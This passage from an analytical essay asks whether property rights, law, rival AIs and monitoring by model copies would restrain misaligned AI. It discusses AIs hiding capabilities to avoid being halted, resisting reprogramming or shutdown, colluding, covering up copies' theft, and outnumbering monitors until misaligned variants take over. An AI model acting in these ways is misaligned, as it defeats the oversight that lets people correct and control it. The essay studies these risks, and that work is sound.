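This part of the model is less informative about the kind of restraint Carlsmith hopes for, because α measures how much the AI cares about what happens to people. The treasurer who thinks stealing is beneath her may leave the money alone without caring much about the members. An AI that firmly refuses to take other people's property could likewise leave them what they own, even if it was nearly indifferent to their welfare. Mohseni counts a constraint inside the AI as a form of alignment, which is reasonable, but then the high values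 in the table apply only to alignment that works through care. A more capable AI has more to gain from breaking the rule, so its aversion to doing so would have to grow with κ unless it was already strong enough to withstand any temptation.

### Which premises carry the argument

The model shows what follows if people lose their leverage, but not that they will lose it. Mohseni assumes that as AI becomes more capable, θ and the AI's bargaining power rise, γ falls, and people lose more if bargaining breaks down. Two developments could end the AI's dependence on people: AI that can do all the work people do, and robots that can run the whole supply chain for computers. But if new tasks for people keep appearing, that dependence might not end, and exchange could keep people well off for a long time.

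The claim that alignment has to become nearly perfect also depends on the AI's goals being insatiable, meaning that as the AI becomes more capable, the value it puts on another unit of resources grows without limit relative to what that unit is worth to people at the share they need. This is plausible for an AI that wants as much of something as possible, because resources help with almost any open-ended goal. It seems much less plausible for an AI whose goals are modest or tied to particular tasks.

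The premise that the AI's goals are insatiable makes a large difference. Mohseni reran all 16,384 combinations with goals whose value did not grow with capability. In about 42% of cases with insatiable goals, people needed an alignment α of at least 0.9 to come out ahead. None of the cases without such goals required that much, but 63% of them still required some alignment. So even if the premise is false, an AI that does not care about people at all may still leave them worse off.

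Growing power also causes a problem before people lose their leverage. Suppose they can still stop the development of a more capable and independent AI, but would let it continue if it could credibly promise them a good enough share later. Once stronger, the AI could demand new terms, so its promise is not credible, and people may halt development even when both sides could have gained from continuing.

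A bit more alignment does not necessarily help. In Mohseni's worked example, people halt wastefully in 65% of possible futures when alignment (α) is 0, 86% when it is 0.8, 43% when it is 0.99, and none when it is at least 0.998. The figure rises at first because a moderately caring AI is generous while it is weak, which gives people more to lose when it becomes strong. An enforceable commitment would solve the problem, but people would have to secure it while they still had enough leverage to get good terms.

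### Law instead of shared values

The economist Robin Hanson thinks people worry too much about what AIs will value. In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, he points out that over recent millennia people have learned to keep the peace with strangers very unlike themselves through trade, contracts, law and treaties. The strangers have to be similar enough to use these methods, but they can want quite different things.

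Hanson compares a future with far more capable robots to retiring in a foreign country. You would have few skills to sell there, so you would mostly care whether the locals respected your property. If they relied on the law that protected your property to keep the peace among themselves, you could live on your savings for a long time, and in a rich enough economy even modest savings would buy a comfortable life.

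*How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?* replies that an AI with our values would be far better for us than one we only trade with. We gain a lot from trading with the world economy, but we would gain much more if everyone in it wanted above all to please us. That is a good reason to want alignment as well as law, but it does not show that law would fail.

Hanson's view is attractive because it doesn't require AIs to care about people. AIs would need property law to protect them from one another, and seizing human property might weaken that law. But laws can exclude people. The slave owners in Hart's example had strict rules against theft, which didn't protect the slaves. AIs could likewise agree that the rules covered only AIs, and the boundary would be easy to draw.

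Barnett argues in *Consider granting AIs freedom* (2024) that legal rights would also make AI systems less dangerous while they were still too weak to take over. If developers modify or shut down any AI that reveals goals of its own, an AI with such goals has a reason to hide them or to escape. If it could own property and make contracts, it could pursue its goals openly. Barnett imagines an AI of roughly human ability that wants as many paperclips as possible. If it stole, it could be imprisoned or deactivated and unable to make paperclips, so it would do better to earn money and buy them.

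He thinks norms would also restrain such an AI. In his view, property rights and contracts spread because they helped people work together, and people only later came to value them for their own sake. He expects rational AIs to adopt similar norms when they face similar problems. But an AI without equals would not face the same problems, since it could achieve many of its goals without anyone's cooperation.

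Barnett replies that such an AI would also have less reason to harm us. Hunter-gatherers have little influence on the modern world, so they almost never obstruct anyone's plans. If they controlled the major governments, people who disliked their policies would have a reason to fight them. Similarly, as people lose influence, AIs will be able to harm them more easily but will gain less by doing so.

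The history of hunter-gatherers is not very reassuring, however. Farmers and settlers took most of their land because they wanted it, and the weakness of its owners made it easier to take. Barnett considers the related worry that AIs might treat people as people treat wild animals, which suffer when someone clears a forest for other reasons. He replies that people can negotiate and make agreements, and might enhance their own abilities to keep up. He also suggests that AIs might protect less capable agents because each AI expects newer ones to overtake it, but a rule protecting outdated AIs would not have to protect people.

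Mohseni agrees with part of Barnett's argument. If an AI can get all it wants without taking what people have, people lose nothing when bargaining fails and can go on living as before. But an AI with insatiable goals would want their land and energy. People may also want more than a comfortable income. If they value being able to correct the AI, and correction would interfere with its goals, they need it to care enough to accept correction. The care this requires does not grow with the AI's capability, so it can be well short of perfect.

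In the comments on Barnett's essay, Byrnes objects that letting an AI own property would not end its conflicts with the law. If an AI wants paperclips and a secret pandemic would get it more of them, it has the same kind of reason to start one as it had to acquire property illegally. Barnett cites the political scientist James Fearon, who argued that rational parties fight because bargaining fails, not merely because they want different things. Byrnes answers that a successful bargain may amount to extortion, with terms that get worse for people as they have less to offer.

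Barnett replies that people would still be better off than if AIs had never existed, because trade creates wealth for everyone, though he admits he has not fully defended this claim. Byrnes's argument is stronger. In Mohseni's model, an agreement may leave both sides better off than a breakdown would, but still leave people much worse off than they were before AI.

### Rights to trade and own property

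Salib and Goldstein (2026), who develop the legal proposal further in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that present law would probably trap people and capable AIs in a prisoner's dilemma. An AI company would prefer a system whose goals overlap with its own by 80% to one whose goals overlap by 40%, so it has a reason to reprogram or replace the 40% system. That AI has a reason to resist, and each side does best by disabling the other. Threatening the AI with further punishment achieves little, because it already expects to lose everything.

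Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, much as corporations can. People might then offer an AI computing power in return for a cure for a deadly cancer. A court could enforce a deal of that size, but not a treaty in which the two sides promised not to destroy each other, because the victim would no longer exist to sue. The prospect of billions of these small deals could make peace worth more to both sides than victory. An AI with property would also have something to lose, so ordinary fines could deter it.

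People usually lose the power to punish because the offender has become too strong, but they can also lose it by leaving the offender so badly off that no further punishment matters. If Salib and Goldstein are right, people could gain leverage over an AI by giving it property that they could later take away.

Salib and Goldstein accept that their proposal works only for AIs of moderate power. People can switch off weaker ones. An AI that could reliably overpower humanity might need nothing from people and face no risk in attacking them. Salib and Goldstein think the range in between is very wide, partly because comparative advantage could keep people valuable to AIs that are better at everything. The proposal might therefore work for years, but it offers no protection from the far more capable AI that the objection from peers is about.

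Mohseni argues that rights to trade protect people only while an AI gains more from further trade than from taking what they have. If laws still bind an AI after people have lost their leverage, something else must be enforcing them. It could be another AI, in which case it matters whether that AI cares about people. It could also be a constraint built into the AI itself, which is a kind of alignment.

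This answer does not adequately address Hanson's suggestion that an AI might enforce the law on behalf of people because it needed the same law for its own protection, even if it didn't care about them. We can treat this as another source of γ. If an AI would lose more by excluding people from the law than by leaving them the share they need, it has a selfish reason to leave them alone. When that share is a fifth of all resources, the damage to the law would have to be enormous. If better technology reduced the share to a thousandth, a small risk of disorder might be enough. Hanson's case is therefore strongest if people need very few resources and excluding them would unsettle the agreements among the AIs.

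### Niceness and dependence

In March 2016, Yudkowsky asked the economist Bryan Caplan which part of the argument for AI risk he denied. Caplan agreed that AIs are not automatically nice, but he thought this was a flimsy reason to worry, because no creature, group or species is automatically nice, including humanity. He found it plausible that some AIs would be dangerous, but only because governments would deliberately make them so. This scared him no more than the dangerous governments that already exist.

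If people live fairly safely among others who are not automatically nice, something else must be protecting them. One of Caplan's readers replied that people are nice within their groups because they depend on one another and compete with other groups. A very capable AI that does not depend on us would not have this reason to be nice. Caplan's comparison with other species does not answer this version of the objection from peers, because most species that people live alongside are much weaker than we are.

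Another reason Caplan did not worry was that he did not expect AI to become much more capable very quickly. A slow change would give people more time to notice that they were losing leverage and respond. But in Mohseni's model, people end up in the same position once θ reaches 1 and γ falls below x_h, whether this takes two years or fifty.

### What developers can still withhold

Today's AI systems depend on people to make their chips, maintain their data centres and supply their electricity. Developers can also decide which models people get to use. Salib and Goldstein mention Mythos, a model Anthropic announced in April 2026 but considered too dangerous to release to the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws.

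Anthropic held Mythos back because of what it could do, not as a sanction for anything it had done. But a company could withhold or retire a misbehaving model in the same way. The Mythos case does not show whether the prospect of that would deter an AI.

Salib and Goldstein think that people can reliably control today's AI systems, however much the systems' goals conflict with ours, and that these systems are still too weak to compete seriously with people.

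If they are right, this control depends on the models being weak rather than on their having good goals, and developers are working hard to make them more capable. In Mohseni's terms, we have some reason to think that κ and θ are still low enough, but not that α is high.

Tests may also become less reliable when people most need them. Mohseni considers a case in which people would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable. If such AIs are not too common and hiding is easy enough, all of them hide their ability, including the well-aligned ones, because each prefers to keep running. People then learn little from test results about how capable the AIs are, and catching one hiding does not show that it is misaligned. If people instead halted only AIs that failed alignment tests, an aligned AI would not have the same reason to hide its abilities, though a misaligned one would still have a reason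 to hide its goals.

Mohseni recommends tracking how much AI still depends on people for labour, chips and power, as well as how capable it is. These can change separately. A model might become much better at science while still relying on human electricians, and better robots might make it far more independent without improving its reasoning.

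## Whether AI systems would restrain one another

An AI that outclasses every human may still have equals among other companies' models, and that rough equality could last long after humans have fallen behind. People might hope to live safely under such a balance, as small countries have sometimes lived between great powers that would not let each other conquer them.

### Rivals that watch each other

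In *can dumb apes plan for future ai*, the science-fiction writer David Brin (2023) argues that competition under fair rules is the only thing that has ever kept cheating down, citing markets, democracy, science, courts and sports as examples. A lawyer looks hard for lies in the other side's case because she gains by finding one. Brin wants the most capable AIs to do the same to each other. They would need incentives to become separate individuals, and rewards, such as extra memory and processing power, for exposing their rivals' faults.

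Having AIs check one another would help with the slowness of human coalitions. A rival AI might spot in seconds a fraud that a human auditor would never understand. But this works only if the AIs really are rivals. Brin says in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Come About?* that this kind of accountability needs a diversity of types, designs and minds. If one company or government controls all the most capable AIs, they have little reason to expose one another. Brin is no more hopeful about a future in which AIs copy themselves without limit and spread through every system.

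Eric Drexler, then a researcher at Oxford, proposed "open agencies", in which many AI systems with different roles work on a problem under human guidance, instead of one unified agent. He also claims that people can readily avoid collusion among superintelligent oracles (systems that only answer questions) without making them less intelligent. Collusion might be hard if, for example, one system drafts a plan, another looks for dangers in it and a third estimates its cost. To get a harmful plan past the humans, all three would have to recognise the chance, settle on the same plan, possibly without any way to talk, and trust one another not to expose it.

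In the debate that followed Grace's essay, one participant compared a conspiracy of AIs to a military coup. Soldiers could seize power in most countries if they acted together, but plotters have to recruit a large part of the army in secret, and a soldier willing to break his oath to the state may also betray them. Many coups fail for this reason. The same participant argued that a takeover gets harder as AI improves, because other AIs will be defending the world. The 168 soldiers who began the Spanish conquest of the Inca Empire, for example, would have little chance against a modern army.

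Grace's two critics thought collusion would become fairly likely at some point, though they were not sure the case for worrying depended on it. Neither side had much evidence. The comparison with coups implies, as its author pointed out, that making AIs more cooperative may be good or bad, because conspirators need to cooperate too.

### A truce that leaves people out

Even if rival AIs restrain each other, that restraint may cover only how they treat each other. Two AIs could agree never to attack each other's data centres and then compete to buy up the world's farmland. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) mentions an experiment in which AI agents setting prices for competing sellers refrained from undercutting each other, so consumers paid more than the competitive price.

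A balance among AIs would protect people only if at least one strong AI cared what happened to them, or lost something when another AI harmed them. That AI would also have to be able to punish the offender. Neighbours who protect a child from a violent parent meet both requirements. An AI that cared about people might meet only the first, if the other AIs were indifferent to people and united against it.

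People could lose out even without open conflict. Grace's critics described a future in which AIs mostly keep the law and people own the economy on paper, but find it harder and harder to get what they want. One AI might write irresistible advertisements while another protected customers from them, and nobody knows which would win. The participant on the other side replied that people already live among corporations that sometimes outwit them, and are still far better off than in the Stone Age. That is true, but corporations need people as workers and customers, and these AIs might not.

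### Why copies may be poor enforcers

Many of an AI's nearest equals may be copies of itself. Mohseni notes that these copies may bargain with people as a single party. They may also be bad at restraining one another, because copies that want the same outcome have no reason to punish one that harms an outsider to achieve it.

Copies of the same model also make correlated choices. Suppose a company has three monitors check every risky action, and each has a 10% chance of approving a harmful one. If their mistakes are independent, all three will approve about one harmful action in a thousand, but three copies with the same information may all approve one in ten. An argument that persuades one copy to ignore a harmful action will probably persuade the next, whereas a smuggler who has bribed one guard still has to win over another. Real copies are less alike than this, because they see different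 things and their outputs are partly random, but adding a fourth copy still improves safety much less than adding an unrelated monitor.

Correlation between copies has some advantages. A copy that expects the others to choose as it does can't count on being the only one to cheat, so it may decide that cheating isn't worth it. Developers can also learn a lot about a million copies by testing one, though if the result is misleading, they will be wrong about every copy.

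A bad record may also fail to attach to the AI instance that earned it. In WIRED's *Give Every AI a Soul—or Else*, Brin proposes that each AI keep a kernel in one physical place, even if most of its activity happens elsewhere. The kernel would prove which AI it is, much as a driver's licence identifies a driver, so other AIs would know whom they were dealing with. This would help with tracing, but a driver fears losing her licence because she wants to keep driving. An instance that will stop running when its task ends anyway, or that cares only about a result its copies will keep pursuing, has little to fear from losing its identity.

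There is some evidence that models judge their own work leniently. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) reports that models judge the same action more leniently when it appears to be their own, especially if it is incorrect code or a harmful action on a computer. *K-Bench* (2026) used three models to score work on scientific tasks without telling them whose it was. GPT-5.6 Sol was the strictest judge overall, but it scored its own work 0.83 points higher, relative to everyone else's, than the other judges did. That is about twice the gap between the top two models. By the same measure, Grok 4.5 favoured itself by only 0.11 points. GPT-5.6 Sol also ranked another model from the same company second of nine, while both other judges ranked it fourth.

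Other results are more mixed. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) cites a test of 20 judges on pairs of answers of equal quality, in which eight favoured their own answers and nine marked them down. Copies that overrate their own style could be too lenient to monitor one another well, even without colluding.

### What could set copies against each other

Two copies of an AI model can have identically worded goals and still conflict. If each copy's goal is for *itself* to have the most computing power, they are rivals, because only one can succeed. They have no such conflict if the goal is for there to be as many paperclips as possible, since it makes no difference which copy makes them. Which kind of goal a model has depends on its training, and its developer may not know which it is.

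Copies can also work for different people, as when one negotiates for a buyer and another for the seller, each with its own instructions and secrets. Software can end up in a dispute without anything like ambition. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner, 2026) gives the example of bots on Wikipedia whose conflicts went on for a long time. But two copies that disagree about a price may still agree about something that matters more to both, such as avoiding retraining.

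The best reason for copies of an AI model to police each other may be their shared reputation. A bank that catches one copy stealing will probably stop using the model. Suppose there are a thousand copies, a theft gains the thief 50, and there is a 10% chance that people find out, in which case every copy loses 20. A thief that cares only about itself steals, because it gains 50 and expects to lose only 2. The other 999 each expect to lose 2 and gain nothing, so they have good reason to stop it. If the copies care about their total instead, no copy should want to steal, because together they would gain 50 and expect to lose 2,000.

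After the theft, however, each copy loses 20 if the truth comes out and nothing if it doesn't, so the copies have a reason to hide what happened. A shared reputation therefore gives them a motive both to prevent misconduct and to cover it up. People could weaken the motive to cover it up by treating a model much less harshly when one of its own copies reports the offence. None of this would restrain copies that no longer needed customers.

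### Models that face themselves

Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, tested whether language models behave differently when told they are playing against themselves. Pairs of models played a 20-round public goods game with a multiplier of 1.6, and each model received 10 points per round. Some were told they were playing "another AI agent", and others that they were playing their own model. In the first two studies, the second statement was false, because GPT-4o was playing Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 4 was playing Qwen3.

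In the first study, when both players had instructions to maximise their own points, each model gave 2.0 to 3.3 points more per round if it thought it was facing itself. When both had instructions to put collective welfare first, each gave 0.4 to 2.8 points less. The first result makes sense if a selfish player expects a copy of itself to make the same choice. Long and Teplica suspect something like this, but the models seldom mentioned playing themselves. Nobody has a good explanation for the second result.

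Neither effect was robust. In the second study, Long and Teplica reworded the instructions, stopped reminding the models whom they were facing, and stopped asking for their reasons. The effect on two selfish players shrank to less than 0.7 points, and was positive for some models and negative for others.

Only the third study used real copies, with four instances of the same model playing 50 games in each condition. Knowing that the others were copies made a significant difference in 7 of 12 comparisons. Among copies told to look after themselves, those of Qwen3 gave as many as 2.5 points more when they knew, those of Sonnet 4 gave about the same, and those of Llama 4 started holding back earlier in the game. So knowing they were playing copies did not always make them cooperate. This is only weak evidence that self-regarding goals can keep copies from cooperating, because following an instruction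 for twenty rounds is very different from having a goal.

Groups made up of copies of a single model can differ greatly depending on the model. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026) had six models each play a similar game in groups of their own copies, with 20 tokens per player and no communication.

| Model | Cooperation rate | Average contribution out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 100% | 10.0 |
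| GPT-4o | 99.7% | 9.95 |
| Gemini | 96% | 12.0 |
| DeepSeek | 64% | 8.44 |
| Grok | 16% | 1.52 |
| Qwen | 0% | 0.00 |

Human groups usually contain both contributors and free riders, and the contributors get angry with the free riders. This could not happen in the Qwen groups, which had no contributors, or in the Claude groups, which had no free riders. In both, the result depended on the character that the copies shared and hardly at all on how they treated offenders, so people who rely on a population of copies are taking a risk on that one character.

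### Sanctions among AI agents

In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. After its partner defected once, GPT-4 never cooperated again, even though the partner cooperated in every later round. GPT-4 may not have been punishing its partner, though its play resembled the grim strategy. When told in advance that the other player would defect once and otherwise cooperate, it defected in every round, which earned it the most points. It did start to forgive when told that players sometimes make mistakes. GPT-4 is now a very old model, so the result is mainly of historical interest.

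Newer work casts doubt on whether punishment restrains AI agents as it restrains people. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) ran a public goods game in which each point spent on punishment destroyed three of the target's. The option to punish raises contributions among people, but it lowered them in four of nine open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) found that the option to punish slightly lowered contributions among small, older Qwen models, which almost never retaliated.

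Models that reason at length before acting may be even harder to restrain. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026) describes an experiment by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues with costly sanctions, in which ordinary language models contributed 69% to 94% and reasoning models only 27% to 63%. The reasoning models explicitly concluded that they should free-ride. Similarly, in *Habits of Virtue*, good habits made no clear difference to people who stopped to think.

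AI agents may also tend not to create sanctions. *Internal vs. External* (2026) compared rules that groups of agents wrote for themselves with rules found by an outside optimisation process. The outside process produced a rule that each player should spend a token to punish anyone who had contributed less than 10 in the previous round. One group of agents required each player to contribute at least 1% of their wealth and declared that any shortfall would be deducted automatically, but the simulation had no mechanism for deducting it.

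Whether AI agents favour their own group seems to depend largely on what they see others do. *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026) had models divide resources between their own group and another, using 3.3 million calls. Claude Sonnet 5.5 split the resources evenly at first. It favoured its own group after seeing a history in which that group favoured its own members, and it favoured the outsiders after seeing the opposite history. Claude Opus 5.5 copied generosity to outsiders but not favouritism towards its own group. So AIs need not form a bloc against people just because they are AIs, but some might join one that had already formed.

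### When misaligned agents file the reports

Ye and Steinhardt tried something closer to Brin's proposal by letting AI agents report one another for breaking rules. They simulated marketing agents competing for attention, chatbots competing for users and fishing fleets sharing a lake. Half the agents in each population came from a model they had trained on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to these tasks. In the simplest version, any report removed the accused agent at once.

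The misaligned agents broke the rules more often and also used the reports to get rid of competitors. Among the marketing agents and the chatbots, well-behaved agents disappeared nearly as fast as misaligned ones. Herrmann and colleagues found the same antisocial punishment in some human groups, though the motive there was less clear.

In the fishery, though, the misaligned agents' reports were mostly accurate. An agent that takes too many fish leaves fewer for the others, so even a selfish agent gains by reporting it. A marketing agent that deceives customers does no special harm to other marketing agents, so they gain as much when an honest competitor disappears as when a dishonest one does. The agents therefore enforced a rule well when breaking it hurt them, but badly when breaking it mainly hurt the public. This is the gap in the argument that rivals will check one another. Even the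 fishery, however, collapsed within three rounds when Ye and Steinhardt told the misaligned agents to win at all costs.

They then tried to make the system harder to abuse. In the most reliable version, an agent with v accurate reports and f false ones has a reputation of

(2 + v) / (3 + v + k(1 + 2 + … + f)),

where k sets how heavily false reports count. A new agent starts at 2/3. If k is 3, one false report cuts this to 1/3 and a second to 1/6. A small model checks an accusation only when the reputations behind it add up to at least 2/3, so a newcomer can trigger a check alone but an agent that has just lied cannot. This version came first or second of the five they tested in 11 of 12 combinations of setting and type of misaligned agent.

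That is encouraging for people who want AIs to watch each other. But the agents only supplied information, and somebody outside the competition decided what to do with it. The model that checked the reports was not competing for anything, and humans had written the rules it checked them against.

All these experiments are limited evidence of what powerful AIs would do. The agents had only points at stake, and small changes in how a game is presented can matter more than the incentives. Bin Tareaf found that swapping the order of two options cut one model's cooperation rate by 58 percentage points. He also changed the ultimatum game so that responders got 40 points for refusing, which made it profitable to refuse any lower offer, but only one of twelve models set its cutoff there. Models are trained on text about these games, and many seem to repeat what players usually do. A capable AI that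 planned to collude when it really mattered would also have good reason to report cheats in a simulated fishery.

### When misaligned variants spread

Some variants of a model may leave more resources for people than others do. Mohseni asks which variants will dominate if each grows in proportion to the resources it keeps.

Suppose an aligned variant leaves people a share x_a of its resources and keeps 1 − x_a. A misaligned variant leaves them nothing, but monitors detect it with probability q and then remove a fraction σ of what it has, so on average it keeps 1 − σq. The misaligned variant grows faster when

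σq < x_a.

If aligned variants leave a fifth of their resources for people and a detected offender loses everything, deterrence requires monitors to catch more than one offender in five.

Now suppose the monitors come from the same population as the AIs they watch, and misaligned ones do not report each other. If z is the misaligned share of the population, detection falls to q₀(1 − z), where q₀ is the rate when every monitor is aligned. Setting the expected sanction σq₀(1 − z) equal to x_a gives a tipping point of

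z = 1 − x_a/(σq₀).

With x_a = 0.2, σ = 1 and q₀ = 0.5, the tipping point is 0.6. When 50% of the population is misaligned, monitors still catch 25% of offenders, which is above the 20% needed for the misaligned variants to die out. When 70% is misaligned, monitors catch only 15%, and the misaligned variants take over. If q₀ were halved to 0.25, the tipping point would drop to 0.2. If q₀ were below 0.2, even a rare misaligned variant would spread.

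More generous variants are easier to displace. If these variants left people 40% instead of 20%, the tipping point would again be 0.2, and if people needed only 1%, the tipping point would be 0.98. Better technology under human control would therefore help here too, provided people accepted the smaller share.

Mohseni recommends monitors from outside the population because they don't become less reliable as misaligned variants spread, and so avoid the tipping point. The formula seems to understate the risk from copies, since it assumes that the misaligned share grows gradually. If most of the population ran on one model, a single bad update could push the misaligned share past 0.6 at once.

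In this model, one well-meaning AI among several would not be enough to support people. When several AIs care about people, each benefits from what the others give and would rather leave the giving to them. The AIs that care least give nothing until those that care more have given all they have. The AIs that hold back keep their resources and grow. If nobody sanctions them, the generous AIs end up with too little to support people.

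Mohseni also simulated a population in which 80% of the AIs start with an alignment α of at least 0.99 and only 1% with none. As their capability grows a thousandfold, detection gets worse. If the mix of variants stays fixed, people fall below their pre-AI standard of living 75% of the way along this path. With slow, medium and fast selection among the variants, this happens 68%, 49% and 29% of the way along. These percentages depend on invented settings, but the formula would lead us to expect an earlier decline with faster selection.

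### Breeding instead of natural selection

In the model, AIs multiply by holding on to resources. The philosopher Maarten Boudry (2025), in *The Selfish Machine*, thinks AI doesn't develop this way. He summarises a paper he wrote with Simon Friederich in reply to Hendrycks, who argued that competition between companies and armies will make AIs selfish. Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems vary, inherit traits from earlier versions and succeed or fail partly because of those traits, which is enough for natural selection in a broad sense. The same was true of dogs, but breeders made most of them gentle by not letting aggressive ones reproduce.

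Boudry considers an animal domesticated when people control its reproduction, and by this test AI is still domesticated. Developers decide which models to build and release, and customers decide which ones succeed, so GPT-5 did not come about because GPT-4 defeated other models in the wild. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer because passengers avoid airlines that seem dangerous. He argues that even rival governments have no use for an AI that might turn on its makers.

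This is a good objection to the idea that competition must produce selfish AIs. It is a weaker objection to Mohseni, who counts guided selection by developers as a sanction. For a breeder who puts down every dog that bites, σ is 1 and the outcome depends entirely on q. Boudry quotes Darwin's remark that man can act "only on external and visible characters", and this limit is the main difficulty with breeding AI. Everyone can see a plane crash, but developers, like the judges in Byrnes's argument, cannot select against bad motives that never show in conduct.

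Customers also select for what benefits them. The pricing agents were probably popular with the sellers who used them. Boudry's examples of safe products are mostly ones whose failure would hurt the buyer or the buyer's own country, so they are weaker evidence about harms to outsiders.

Boudry agrees with Hendrycks that superintelligent AIs might well come to want dominance and resist anyone who tried to switch them off if people let them compete in a truly Darwinian environment, where the most ruthless survived and reproduced. But he sees no sign that we are heading there. Hendrycks expects competition to push companies into giving up control a little at a time, so the two disagree mainly about how long people will keep deciding which AIs get copied. By Boudry's test, an AI that could copy itself onto computers its developer did not control would already be feral.
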